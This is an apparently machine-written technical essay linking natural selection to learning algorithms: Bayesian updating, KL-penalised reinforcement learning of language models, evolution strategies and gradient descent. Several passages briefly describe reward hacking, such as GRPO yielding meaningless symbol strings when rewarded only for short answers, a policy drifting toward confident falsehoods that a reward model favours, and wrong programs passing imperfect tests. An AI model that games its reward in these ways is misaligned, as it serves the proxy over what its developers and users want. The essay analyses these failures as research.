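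The argument is weaker over several generations, because Chastain and colleagues assume that alleles of different genes remain independent, so that a genotype's frequency is the product of its alleles' frequencies. In the example, this stops being true after one generation. The allele a₂ has a frequency of 32.8% and b₂ has 49.3%, so independence would put the combination a₂b₂ at 16.2%. Its actual frequency is 17.0%, even if the genes recombine freely. In the next generation, a₂'s average fitness is 1.344, not the 1.352 that independence would give. The equation for one gene is still exact, but applying it again requires genotype frequencies, which allele frequencies alone don't determine.

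Small errors of this kind can change the outcome. Meir and Parkes construct a case with two alleles per gene:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.01 | 1 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1.005 |

Both a₁ and b₁ start at 32%. If the genes are always paired at random, a₁ has an average fitness of 1.0032 and a₂ has 1.0034, as do b₁ and b₂ respectively. The population therefore ends up entirely a₂b₂, with a fitness of 1.005. But if the genes lie close together on a chromosome, with a recombination rate of 0.05, the population ends up entirely a₁b₁, with a fitness of 1.01. Selection makes matching pairs more common than chance would, and slow recombination leaves most of them intact, so a₁ is paired with b₁ often enough for both to spread.

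This example depends on linked genes, whereas the 2012 version explicitly assumes unlinked ones, which have a recombination rate of 0.5. Meir and Parkes found similar cases at other rates, but these become rarer and more fragile as selection gets weaker relative to recombination. For unlinked genes under very weak selection, independence is usually a good approximation, but it isn't the exact identity claimed in the 2012 version, which states that evolution "*is* multiplicative updates".

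The other weakness is that the regret bound Meir and Parkes derive for each gene does not explain why sex is advantageous. Under this bound, the population's average fitness over T generations falls short of the average fitness of any one allele's carriers by at most s² + ln(n) / T, where n is the number of alleles of that gene. Populations under weak selection were already known to converge to an equilibrium where changing the allele of any single gene would not raise fitness, and low regret follows from that convergence.

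A population can also have low regret and still end up with a poor result. One made up entirely of a₂b₂ has no regret, because replacing either allele alone lowers fitness from 1.005 to 1. Replacing both would raise it to 1.01, but the regret bound doesn't cover that change. In simulations with 1,000 random fitness tables, each with eight alleles of one gene and five of the other, Meir and Parkes found that most populations did not end up with the fittest genotype. An asexual population that contains all the genotypes would. In *Game changing mutation*, Edhan and Hellman (2025) prove for a continuous-time model that asexual populations reach the highest fitness available, while sexual ones are guaranteed only to reach a local maximum.

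The argument that convergence makes the regret bound redundant assumes a constant environment. If fitnesses keep changing, a population may never converge, and the bound then gives new information. The bound is simple to derive for an asexual population, because the population is never smaller than the descendants of any one of its types. If a type starts with a share p, the population's average log growth per generation over T generations falls short of that type's by at most ln(1/p) / T. For a type that starts at one in a million, the shortfall over 1,000 generations is at most 0.014 per generation, however much the environment varies.

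Edhan and colleagues call this "virtual convergence" and extend the idea to sexual populations. For these populations, the guarantee can only apply to changes in one gene at a time, because it must also hold in a constant environment, where a population can remain at a₂b₂ indefinitely.

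## Bayesian updating as selection among hypotheses

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of data, does to hypotheses what proportional selection does to types. Suppose someone draws a ball from one of three bags without saying which. Bag X contains 20% red balls, bag Y 60% and bag Z 30%, and before the draw the bags have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ball is red. The two formulas are:

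- Bayes' rule: new probability of i = old probability of i × P(data | i) / P(data)
- selection: qᵢ′ = qᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

P(data | i) is the probability of the data if hypothesis i is true, and P(data) is the average of these probabilities over all the hypotheses.

| Bayesian updating | Selection | Value for X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| prior | frequency before | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| likelihood, P(data \| i) | fitness | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 |
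| marginal likelihood, P(data) | mean fitness | 0.33 |
| posterior | frequency after | 0.364, 0.545, 0.091 |

The posterior matches the bacteria's frequencies after one round because each likelihood is the corresponding fitness (1, 3 or 1.5) divided by five, and the five cancels when the posterior is normalized.

Harper (2009) and Shalizi (2009) noticed the match independently. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* sets out a table much like this one. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi used the analogy to find theorems about Bayesian learning when every hypothesis is wrong. For example, suppose the ball comes from a fourth bag that is half red and half blue, and someone keeps drawing and replacing balls. Over many draws, X's weight is multiplied by an average factor of 0.40 per draw, Z's by 0.46 and Y's by 0.49. Y's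 weight shrinks most slowly, so its posterior probability approaches 1 even though Y is false. Shalizi describes this as selection in a fluctuating environment and proves, under technical conditions, that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence.

The marginal likelihood measures how well a whole set of beliefs predicted the data. A second observer with priors of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gave the red ball a probability of 0.53, so the draw favours that observer over the first by a factor of 1.6. Two bacterial colonies with compositions matching the two observers' priors would grow by factors of 2.65 and 1.65, which have the same ratio. Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, use this match to describe selection among groups as a comparison of Bayesian models.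 They also compare the origin of new kinds of individual, such as multicellular organisms, to adding a level to a model. Their equations identify the grouping with the highest average fitness but do not explain how a group acquires heritable traits of its own.

### Fitness that depends on the population

A likelihood doesn't depend on how strongly anyone believes the hypothesis. Bag Y contains 60% red balls whether we assign it a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, hawks do worse as they become more common. Harper therefore classes Bayesian updating as a special case of selection, in which fitness doesn't depend on frequency.

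The difference affects whether order matters. Drawing a red ball and then a blue one gives the same posterior as drawing the blue one first, about 0.508, 0.381 and 0.111, because the same factors multiply in either order. Suppose instead that half of a population are hawks, and each animal has two offspring plus its average payoff from contests. If a season of contests comes first and a drought then halves the number of hawks, they end up as 33.3% of the population. If the drought comes first, hawks are rarer when the contests begin, so they do better and end up at 36%.

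Harper also shows that a Bayesian measure of progress, the KL divergence of the stable mix from the current population, still works in such games. Under the replicator equation, this divergence keeps falling as a population approaches a stable mix. When the stable mix is half hawks, the divergence is 0.223 for a population with 20% hawks, 0.020 at 40%, and zero at 50%.

### Mutation and finite populations

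Bayes' rule has no counterpart to mutation. It never turns one hypothesis into another, so a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero. Larger Bayesian models can include such changes (Akyıldız, 2017, *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*). In a *hidden Markov model*, for example, the true state can change between observations. Suppose that after each draw, if bag Y is in use, there is a 10% chance that someone replaces it with bag Z. After a red ball, the probabilities of the three bags for the next draw are 0.364, 0.491 and 0.145. Selection gives the same numbers if 10% of Y's descendants mutate into Z.

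In the hidden Markov model, though, the 10% describes how the world changes, so a wrong figure makes the beliefs wrong. As a mutation rate, it describes copying errors, which occur whether or not the environment has changed. Akyıldız adds that such models typically forget old observations exponentially fast, and so compares evolution more to tracking a moving target than to learning.

*Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2025) extends the match to continuous time and continuously varying traits. For fixed data, the replicator equation carries the prior smoothly to the posterior if fitness is the logarithm of the likelihood. In the example, the probabilities halfway through this process are 0.483, 0.418 and 0.099. If fitness also depends on the population's average, the result is no longer the correct posterior, but this can help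 when the model is wrong. In simple linear tracking problems with an unknown bias in the assumed motion, Pathiraja and Wacker find settings that minimise the long-run error and also estimate its size correctly. Most of these settings make fitness depend on the population.

Real populations are finite, so chance also affects the shares. Particle filters similarly approximate a posterior with a limited number of sampled hypotheses. *Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) finds them equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample weighted by fitness. With ten particles, there is a 39% chance that none represents bag Z after the red ball. Later evidence for Z would then have no effect unless something like mutation reintroduced Z.

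### Fitness without a probability model

The posterior of 0.545 for bag Y is justified because the likelihoods come from a probability model of the draw. Each bag's probabilities for red and blue add to one, so a bag that makes red more likely must make blue less likely. A red ball raises Y's probability from 0.3 to 0.545, and a blue one lowers it to 0.179. Weighted by the chances of red and blue, 0.33 and 0.67, these posteriors average to the prior of 0.3, so nobody can expect in advance that evidence will make them more confident in Y.

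Suppose instead that the hypotheses are rumours. Each person spreading X is replaced in the next round by one person spreading it, each person spreading Y by three, and each person spreading Z by an average of 1.5. The shares again become 0.364, 0.545 and 0.091, but now they do so whether the ball is red or blue. We could divide 1, 3 and 1.5 by five and call the results the probabilities of some event, but that event would carry no information about the bag. Y's share is the proportion of these people who spread Y, which gives no one a reason to believe Y to that degree.

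*Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* (Campbell, 2016) argues that natural selection is literally Bayesian inference. It defines inference as any process whose equations contain a Bayesian update, and the equations of natural selection contain one. By this definition, the spread of rumours is inference too. The definition covers the arithmetic of updating but omits the reason for trusting a posterior.

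Shalizi remarks that all but one of the paper's main results would also hold for multiplicative weights with a different measure of loss, as long as the average loss per round converges. The exception is the theorem that bounds how far the combined predictions can be from the true probabilities. Selection can therefore reliably find the types with the highest long-run fitness without producing an accurate forecast.

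### Payoffs as evidence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out when the payoffs of a game can serve as evidence. In the usual approach, each strategy is a hypothesis about what the opponent will do, and its payoffs are the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the opponent's actions. Adding the same constant to every strategy's payoff against a given action is allowed because it doesn't affect the replicator equation.

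The hawk–dove game passes this test. With suitable constants, playing hawk corresponds to the hypothesis that the next opponent is a dove with probability 0.73, and playing dove corresponds to the hypothesis that it is a hawk with probability 0.73. While most opponents are doves, the evidence favours the hypothesis matched to playing hawk, so hawks spread. The likelihoods are fixed, but the data are opponents drawn from the population, so its composition still affects which strategy gains.

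A game fails the test if one strategy does better than another against every action of the opponent. No hypothesis can give every possible outcome a higher probability than another hypothesis, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The spread of the rumours fails for the same reason. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that with two strategies, such dominance, including cases with some ties, is the only obstacle. With more strategies there are other obstacles, and almost every game fails the test if a player has more strategies than the opponent.

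They then examine a different fitness function, which Ay and Erb proposed in 2005 and which has a Bayesian reading in every game. The replicator equation stays the same, but the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities replace the probabilities themselves:

- standard fitness of strategy i: Σ payoff(i, k) × probability of k
- logarithmic fitness of strategy i: Σ payoff(i, k) × ln(probability of k)

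Here k runs over the opponent's actions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defecting earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the opponent cooperates half the time, the standard fitnesses are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The logarithmic fitnesses are −2.08 for cooperating and −4.16 for defecting, so cooperation increases. This happens at every mixed starting point, and both players end up cooperating even though defection strictly dominates.

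The reversal occurs because logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a larger payoff lowers the score. On the Bayesian reading, the payoff no longer measures how much a player gains. A payoff of 5 means that the hypothesis predicts five occurrences of an action, which are less probable than three. In a game where cooperation is the dominant strategy and benefits both players, the same change leads both to defect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the logarithmic version as the better standard of behaviour. It is an open question whether any practical learning algorithm follows the logarithmic version.

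### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule also describes the goal of training a language model with a KL penalty. If β is the price of each unit of divergence from the frozen reference model, the developers want the policy π that maximises

V − β × KL(π, reference)

where KL(π, p) is the average under π of ln(π/p). The solution is

π*(response) = reference(response) × exp(R / β) / C

where R is the response's reward and C makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for R, which gives R = β ln(π*/reference) + β ln C, and substitute it into the objective:

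V − β × KL(π, reference) = β ln C − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. The replicator equation reaches the same policy at time 1/β, and Hedge reaches it in one step with a learning rate of 1/β.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the likelihood. If the rewards of X, Y and Z are ln 0.2, ln 0.6 and ln 0.3 and β is 1, the best policy is again 0.364, 0.545 and 0.091. The objective then equals −1.109, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood 0.33. The reference policy scores −1.239, and the difference of 0.131 is its KL divergence from the posterior. Statisticians call approximating a posterior by maximizing such an objective *variational inference*.

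The likelihood can be read as the probability of accepting a response. With the usual rewards of 1, 3 and 1.5 and β = 1, suppose the reference model generates responses and we accept every Y, 13.5% of the X and 22.3% of the Z. The accepted responses are 20.1% X, 74.3% Y and 5.5% Z, which are exactly the best policy's probabilities. The posterior is therefore the distribution of the reference model's accepted responses, not a belief about which responses are true. If the reward model gives a higher reward to a confident falsehood than to the truth, the posterior will shift toward the falsehood too. Korbak and colleagues stress that reward models are imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and that in two studies the people who supplied the preferences agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

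The form of the equation also restricts the outcome very little. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is a logarithmic correction to the reference model and the optimum is exactly the desired distribution. The same method works for any target that gives every response some probability. For example, with β = 1, rewards of −0.59, 0.11 and 1.20 make X, Y and Z equally likely. Almost any policy is the posterior for some reward, so describing a trained model as a posterior explains little unless the reward has an independent justification.

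### Keeping only the responses that pass

When a program checks whether a response is acceptable, the natural likelihood is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The posterior is then the reference model with the failures removed. If X and Z pass and Y fails, the probabilities of X and Z become 0.857 and 0.143, in the same six-to-one ratio as before. Developers can sample from this posterior without training by discarding failures and generating again, but this takes many attempts if passes are rare.

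Training with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail reaches the same policy only in the limit as β goes to zero, because when β is positive, exp(R/β) makes failures rarer without eliminating them. But when β is exactly zero, there is no penalty, so any policy that always passes is optimal, including one that repeats a single response. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and note that it can happen even if the reward is perfect.

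According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small positive β can also lead to collapse if the network cannot represent the filtered model exactly. Suppose half of the reference model's output passes, spread evenly over 1,000 responses. Training might produce either of two policies:

| Policy | Pass rate | KL from reference | Objective at β = 0.01 | Objective at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
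| All 1,000 responses, with 1% failures | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| One passing response every time | 1 | 7.60 | 0.924 | 0.992 |

At the lower β, the repetitive policy scores better because the penalty no longer outweighs its 1% advantage in pass rate. The filtered model would beat both, but it isn't available. The paper describes its conclusion as a qualitative prediction.

A policy can also become more concentrated without the reward contributing. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates this effect from the reward's by raising the reference probabilities to a power before multiplying by exp(R/β). With a power of 2 and equal rewards, the probabilities in the running example change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. In Bayesian terms, this changes the prior without adding evidence.

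### The optimum and the path to it

All of this describes the optimal policy, not the training steps towards it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that nobody computes the optimal policy for a large language model by listing all its responses. PPO, for example, only approximates it.

In the running example with β = 1, Bayesian updating lowers Z's probability from 0.1 to 0.055, but the first steps of the plain policy gradient raise it. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, where the penalty's gradient is zero, so the extra factor of π raises Z's probability just as it does without a penalty. Stopping training at that point would leave Z's probability further from the posterior than when it started.

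Training often stops early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the Bayesian result as only suggestive of what happens in practice. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score but produced no more true reward than stopping early at the same KL divergence. Stopping early also keeps a model near its reference, but the formula for π* doesn't determine which nearby policy the model reaches.

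Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. The Bayesian account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training in experiments by Bai and colleagues. The formula implies this relation only for small changes, for which the gain in reward is approximately proportional to 1/β and the divergence to 1/β².

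## Selection among parameter vectors and its gradient-descent limit

A type can also be a complete setting of a model's parameters, which makes the population a collection of parameter vectors. The covariance that REINFORCE computes over actions then has a counterpart over these vectors. If the vectors are close together, one round of selection moves their mean almost exactly along the gradient of fitness.

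### A cloud with a bell-curve shape

Start with a single parameter. Draw a large population of values x from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ², and let each value multiply by its fitness F(x). If offspring copy their parents, the Price equation gives the change in the mean:

Δθ = Cov(F, x) / F̄

For a normal distribution, the score with respect to θ is (x − θ) / σ². By the same argument as for REINFORCE, the slope of average fitness F̄ with respect to θ is the covariance of fitness with the score, Cov(F, x) / σ². So

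Δθ = (σ² / F̄) × slope of F̄

The formula is exact for a cloud of any width. With many parameters, each with independent noise of equal variance, the gradient replaces the slope. The resulting step is also a natural gradient step, because the Fisher information about the centre of such a cloud is 1/σ² for every parameter.

The slope is that of the cloud's average fitness, which matches the slope of fitness at the cloud's centre only as σ shrinks. Suppose F(x) = 10 + 2x − sin(10x), a steady rise with a ripple on it, and the cloud is centred on 0. Average fitness is then 10 for any σ. At x = 0, the ripple makes fitness fall at a rate of 8. The last column shows what gradient ascent would do with a learning rate of σ²/10.

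| σ | Slope of average fitness | Change in mean after selection | Gradient ascent from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −7.95 | −0.0000795 | −0.00008 |
| 0.1 | −4.07 | −0.0041 | −0.008 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.017 | −0.072 |

The narrowest cloud moves almost as gradient ascent would. The widest covers about one whole ripple, so the ripple's ups and downs cancel and the cloud moves the other way, up the steady rise. Gradient ascent in small steps would stop at a minor peak at −0.137.

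Selection also narrows the cloud. Suppose fitness is exp(−x²/2), which peaks at 0, and the cloud starts with mean 2 and variance 1. After one round, the mean is 1 and the variance is one half. With no new variation, the next two rounds bring the mean to 0.67 and then 0.5. If an algorithm redraws the cloud with variance 1 after each round, the same two rounds bring the mean to 0.5 and then 0.25. In nature, mutation and similar processes have to restore the variance, which Frank notes can take a while after strong selection.

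### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies estimate this covariance from a sample. In the version that Qiu and colleagues used on language models, the update is

new θ = θ + α × average of Zε over the copies

where α is the learning rate, ε is a copy's noise vector and Z is its rescaled score. On average, the step is ασ times the gradient of the cloud's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the copies' rewards. Selection divides by average fitness instead. As a result, neither adding 10 to every reward nor multiplying every reward by 10 affects the update.

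Earlier evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30 for models with up to eight billion parameters. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. With the same number of training evaluations, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither PPO nor GRPO got it above 0.5%.

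They also trained a model to give short answers, rewarding only length. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick that works for one parameter vector usually fails for its neighbours, so it does little for the average reward of a cloud. This is the same smoothing that kept the ripple from affecting the widest cloud. The explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for it, and the result comes from one task.

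Evolution strategies mostly lost their advantage in accuracy in a later comparison. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested both methods on four tasks with two small models, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown, evolution strategies scored 15.2% with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, close to the 16.8% in the earlier work, but GRPO scored 37.6%, compared with at most 14.5% in Qiu and colleagues' tests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO scored 56.4%, compared with 14.8% in the earlier work, and evolution strategies scored 53.0%, compared with 37.3%. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the GRPO implementation, its settings or the evaluation differed between the studies. Much of the original gap seems to reflect a weak GRPO baseline.

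Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, got a result more favourable to evolution strategies on a newer Qwen model with four billion parameters. After 300 rounds, evolution strategies scored higher than GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. So the two methods are roughly comparable in accuracy, and which one does better depends on the model and settings.

### Thirty copies and four billion directions

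Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the parameters much farther from the original model than GRPO did. After training on Countdown, the distance was 87.28 for evolution strategies and 1.00 for GRPO.

Most of this distance is noise. Suppose some parameter has no effect on reward. Its noise still enters the weighted average, and the average of 30 random numbers is rarely zero, so the parameter takes a small random step in every round. For d such parameters, T rounds and N copies, the expected squared distance is

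α²Td / N

With α = 0.00075, 100 rounds, four billion parameters and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87, almost exactly what Hoy and colleagues measured. After three more tasks of 100 rounds each, the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.00.

The average step follows the gradient, but each individual step is almost entirely perpendicular to it. If reward is a linear function of the parameters, at most about eight billionths of a step's expected squared length lies along the gradient. The method still learns because moving in most directions hardly affects reward on the task. Genetic drift is similar in that traits that don't affect fitness change at random, and do so faster in smaller populations.

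The large movement in parameter space under evolution strategies may harm other skills, though not all of them equally. Abdi and colleagues continued training on Countdown with evolution strategies after accuracy had levelled off at around 200 rounds. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value, while under GRPO it stayed stable. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, training on four tasks in a row lowered the score on a general-knowledge test from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and raised it to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

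A larger population would reduce the drift only slowly, since cutting the distance to a tenth takes a hundred times as many copies. The EGGROLL method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces the computation needed for each copy by building each noise matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each copy varies in a very restricted way, but the sum over many copies can still change the matrix in every direction.

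Such a cloud is no longer bell-shaped, so the derivation above doesn't apply directly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that the average update still equals the gradient exactly when the objective is quadratic. This is because the curved part of a quadratic is symmetric about the centre, so its covariance with position is zero. For other objectives, the average update is a transformed version of the smoothed gradient. The restricted noise also reduces precision very little, adding only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a simple linear model at a width of 4,096.

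### The Lande equation

A natural population rarely varies equally in all directions. Its traits have different variances and are often correlated. The *Lande equation* describes how the averages of several traits respond to selection:

response = trait covariance matrix × selection gradient

The selection gradient lists the slope of relative fitness for each trait with the other traits held fixed. If offspring inherit only part of their parents' differences, biologists use the covariance matrix of the inherited part.

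Suppose body length in a bird population has a variance of 4, beak depth has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 3. The selection gradient is 0.1 for length and −0.02 for depth, so selection favours longer bodies and shallower beaks.

- change in length: 4 × 0.1 + 3 × (−0.02) = 0.34
- change in depth: 3 × 0.1 + 9 × (−0.02) = 0.12

Beaks get deeper even though selection favours shallow ones, because long birds tend to have deep beaks and the selection on length is stronger.

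In the Lande equation, each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix acts as a learning rate for one trait, and the off-diagonal entries let selection on one trait change another. If all traits have variance σ² and are uncorrelated, the matrix reduces to a single learning rate, σ², and the equation becomes gradient ascent. If a trait doesn't vary, its row is zero and it stays the same, however strongly selection favours a change.

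### Frank's force–metric–bias law

Frank's law generalises this equation. For a vector of average parameter values θ, it reads

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

He derives the law from the two terms of the Price equation. Regressing fitness on the parameters turns the selection term into the covariance matrix M, which he calls the *metric*, times the vector of slopes f, which he calls the *force*. This step gives the Lande equation. The transmission term becomes the *bias* b, which covers changes in the parameter values themselves. The added term ξ is mean-zero noise. In the limit of a very narrow population, f becomes the gradient and the law applies to a single parameter vector.

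With different choices for each symbol, the law covers many algorithms:

| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | covariance matrix of the traits | regression slopes of fitness | differences between offspring and parents |
| Stochastic gradient descent | one constant for all parameters | gradient | none |
| Newton's method | inverse of the curvature matrix | gradient | none |
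| Adam | smaller for parameters with large recent gradients | gradient | momentum from earlier gradients |

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of data, and the error in this estimate is the noise ξ. Newton's method measures how sharply the performance surface bends and takes longer steps where it bends less. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares.

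Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis", so no training run could contradict it, and it rules out very little. A rule that adds 5 to every parameter in every round fits the law with a bias of 5 and no force. Even without bias and noise, a freely chosen metric can turn the gradient into any step that makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with it. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) and an algorithm takes the step (1, 5), which is mostly sideways. The matrix with rows (1, 5) and (5, 26) turns the gradient into that step, and it is positive definite, as Frank requires of a metric. Saying that an algorithm has the form Mf therefore means that a small enough step in its direction improves performance.

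### From a measured covariance to a chosen matrix

The law applies so broadly only if a chosen matrix can replace the covariance matrix of a real population. Frank, who writes that "a covariance matrix is just a metric matrix", justifies the replacement by pointing out that M, f and b are enough to calculate the change in the mean, without the frequencies of the individual types. The same formula can therefore describe a single vector.

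For one small step, this is correct and substantive. A narrow cloud of parameter vectors with covariance matrix M moves, to a close approximation, by M times the gradient of log fitness. The predicted gain in performance also has the same form in both cases and can't be negative.

The match weakens when steps are large. A gradient learner can take a long step based on the slope at a single point. In the last row of the ripple table, it moves by −0.072, while the cloud whose variance corresponds to that learning rate moves in the opposite direction. A cloud narrow enough to respond to the same slope, with σ = 0.01, would need about 900 rounds to move that far, even if the slope stayed constant and mutation kept restoring the variance.

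A chosen matrix also lacks the constraint that makes the Lande equation informative about organisms, which is that selection can act only on variation the population has. If no bird has an unusually shallow beak for its length, selection can't favor one. Frank acknowledges that a designer may choose M precisely to exploit a gradient in a direction where a population has no variation. Selection uses up a population's variance, but it doesn't use up a chosen matrix. The formula gives the population's next mean, but the round after that depends on which types survived, whereas for a single vector the programmer's rule determines the next matrix.

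A population's covariance matrix measures how spread out its members are, while the matrix in Newton's method measures how the performance surface bends. Frank calls both inverse curvature. In the example with fitness exp(−x²/2), both equal 1 at the start. Newton's method, applied to log fitness, jumps from 2 to the peak at 0 in one step. The population's mean only moves to 1, because its slope is averaged over all the members. Its variance then falls to one half, although the surface bends as much as before. Frank connects the two kinds of curvature by imagining a population in which each parameter vector has a weight that rises exponentially with its performance. He acknowledges that this requires "an arbitrary assumption", since the algorithm has no such population.

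CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts its own covariance matrix, is one intermediate case. It draws an actual sample of parameter vectors and widens the sampling distribution in directions where the surface is straight. Its matrix typically comes to approximate the one used in Newton's method. The matrix is both a covariance and a designer's choice, and Frank's comparison describes what the algorithm does.

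Stochastic gradient descent with small steps has a real counterpart in a narrow population, but Adam's terms match the law's mostly in name. According to Frank, Adam's matrix reflects the size and noisiness of recent gradients instead of inverse curvature. Its bias is a memory of earlier gradients, whereas the corresponding term in a population compares the fitness of variants that changed in different ways. Frank notes that for a single vector the components of bias "lose their statistical meaning".

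### Mutation, selection and the average step

The cloud model starts with variation already in place. Another way to connect selection with gradients is to start with a single parent and let mutation supply the variation. A simple model of this kind clarifies conditions like those cited in *Genes did misalignment first*.

The parent has one mutant offspring and one exact copy, and selection keeps one of them. The mutant's chance of survival rises with its fitness advantage. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, so each mutation that points partly uphill has an equally likely opposite, and the uphill one survives more often. Movements at right angles to the gradient cancel on average, so the average step is along the gradient.

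In one dimension, suppose mutations change the parameter by 0.1 in either direction, the slope of fitness is 2, and the mutant survives with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−advantage)). An uphill mutant has an advantage of 0.2 and survives 55% of the time, while a downhill one survives 45% of the time. The average surviving mutation is therefore a step of about 0.01 uphill.

The argument needs several conditions:

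- The fitness function stays the same over time and doesn't depend on the rest of the population.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities.
- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions.
- Each mutation spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next one appears.
- There is no exchange of genes between lineages.

The last two conditions are especially unrealistic, but others can replace them. If genes mix thoroughly through sex or transfer between organisms, many mutations can spread at once, and each still either reaches the whole population or disappears. The population must also never split into separate species, and mutations must be too small to affect one another's advantage. The first condition in the list rules out contests like the hawk–dove game.

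Critics accept that the average step points along the gradient but deny that this makes the processes equivalent. One objection concerns step size. Doubling the slope doubles the step in gradient descent, but in the mutation model the effect depends on how selection works. If the fitter of the two always survives, every successful step has length 0.1, however steep the slope. With the survival rule above, a slope ten times as steep makes the average step 7.6 times as long, and this factor approaches ten as mutations get smaller. The objection therefore fails in the limit of small mutations if survival depends smoothly on fitness, but holds if the fitter one always survives.

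Another objection is that stochastic gradient descent and random mutation produce different kinds of noise. In stochastic gradient descent, noise comes from the choice of training examples, and one example can affect many parameters. If two parameters have gradients that average zero over the data but always rise and fall together on individual examples, stochastic gradient descent moves the parameters up or down together, whereas random mutation changes them independently. Defenders reply that a changing environment could also favour certain combinations for a while, which would introduce correlations. That is plausible for real organisms, but the proof does not include a changing environment.

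Defenders add that engineers routinely alter step sizes and noise, and that choosing Adam over plain gradient descent rarely affects the conclusions people draw from evolution. Critics answer that different optimisers can find solutions with different properties, so whether a detail matters depends on the conclusion. They also consider the result unsurprising, because the model treats all directions alike except for the slope of fitness, which leaves the gradient as the only direction an average step could follow. Almost any local search by trial and error would pass the same test.

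The two sides differ most over the condition that no new species form. Defenders consider it harmless because gradient descent trains one network and has nothing like speciation. Critics object that it rules out what a real population would do. Because a neural network's performance surface is uneven, they expect even a tightly packed population to split quickly into groups that climb in different directions. The population would then resemble many separate training runs, each of which could end with different parameters.

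## How the equations fare in real training runs

Most of the derivations so far assume exact gradients and a separate logit for every type, but language model training has neither. Researchers have still used the equations to make predictions about training, and several teams have trained models to test those predictions.

### Graders that make mistakes

When a language model learns to write programs, the reward usually comes from running each program on a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass and some correct ones fail. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such errors only slow training or can reverse it.

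They analysed GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group of responses to a prompt. Let p be the probability of a wrong response, controlled by a single logit z. The score for z is 1 − p when the response is wrong and −p when it is right. If f is the average standardised reward of each kind of response, the average change in the logit is proportional to

p(1 − p) f(wrong) − (1 − p)p f(right) = −p(1 − p)[f(right) − f(wrong)]

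Softmax then multiplies the logit change by another p(1 − p) to give the change in probability:

dp/dt = −η [p(1 − p)]² [f(right) − f(wrong)]

Here η is the learning rate. A grader's *true-positive rate* is the share of right responses that it passes, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses that it passes. The first minus the second is J. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, right responses earn J more than wrong ones on average. After division by the standard deviation σ, the gap is J/σ, so

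dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong responses should die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At J = 0, when the grader passes right and wrong responses equally often, their proportions should stay the same on average.

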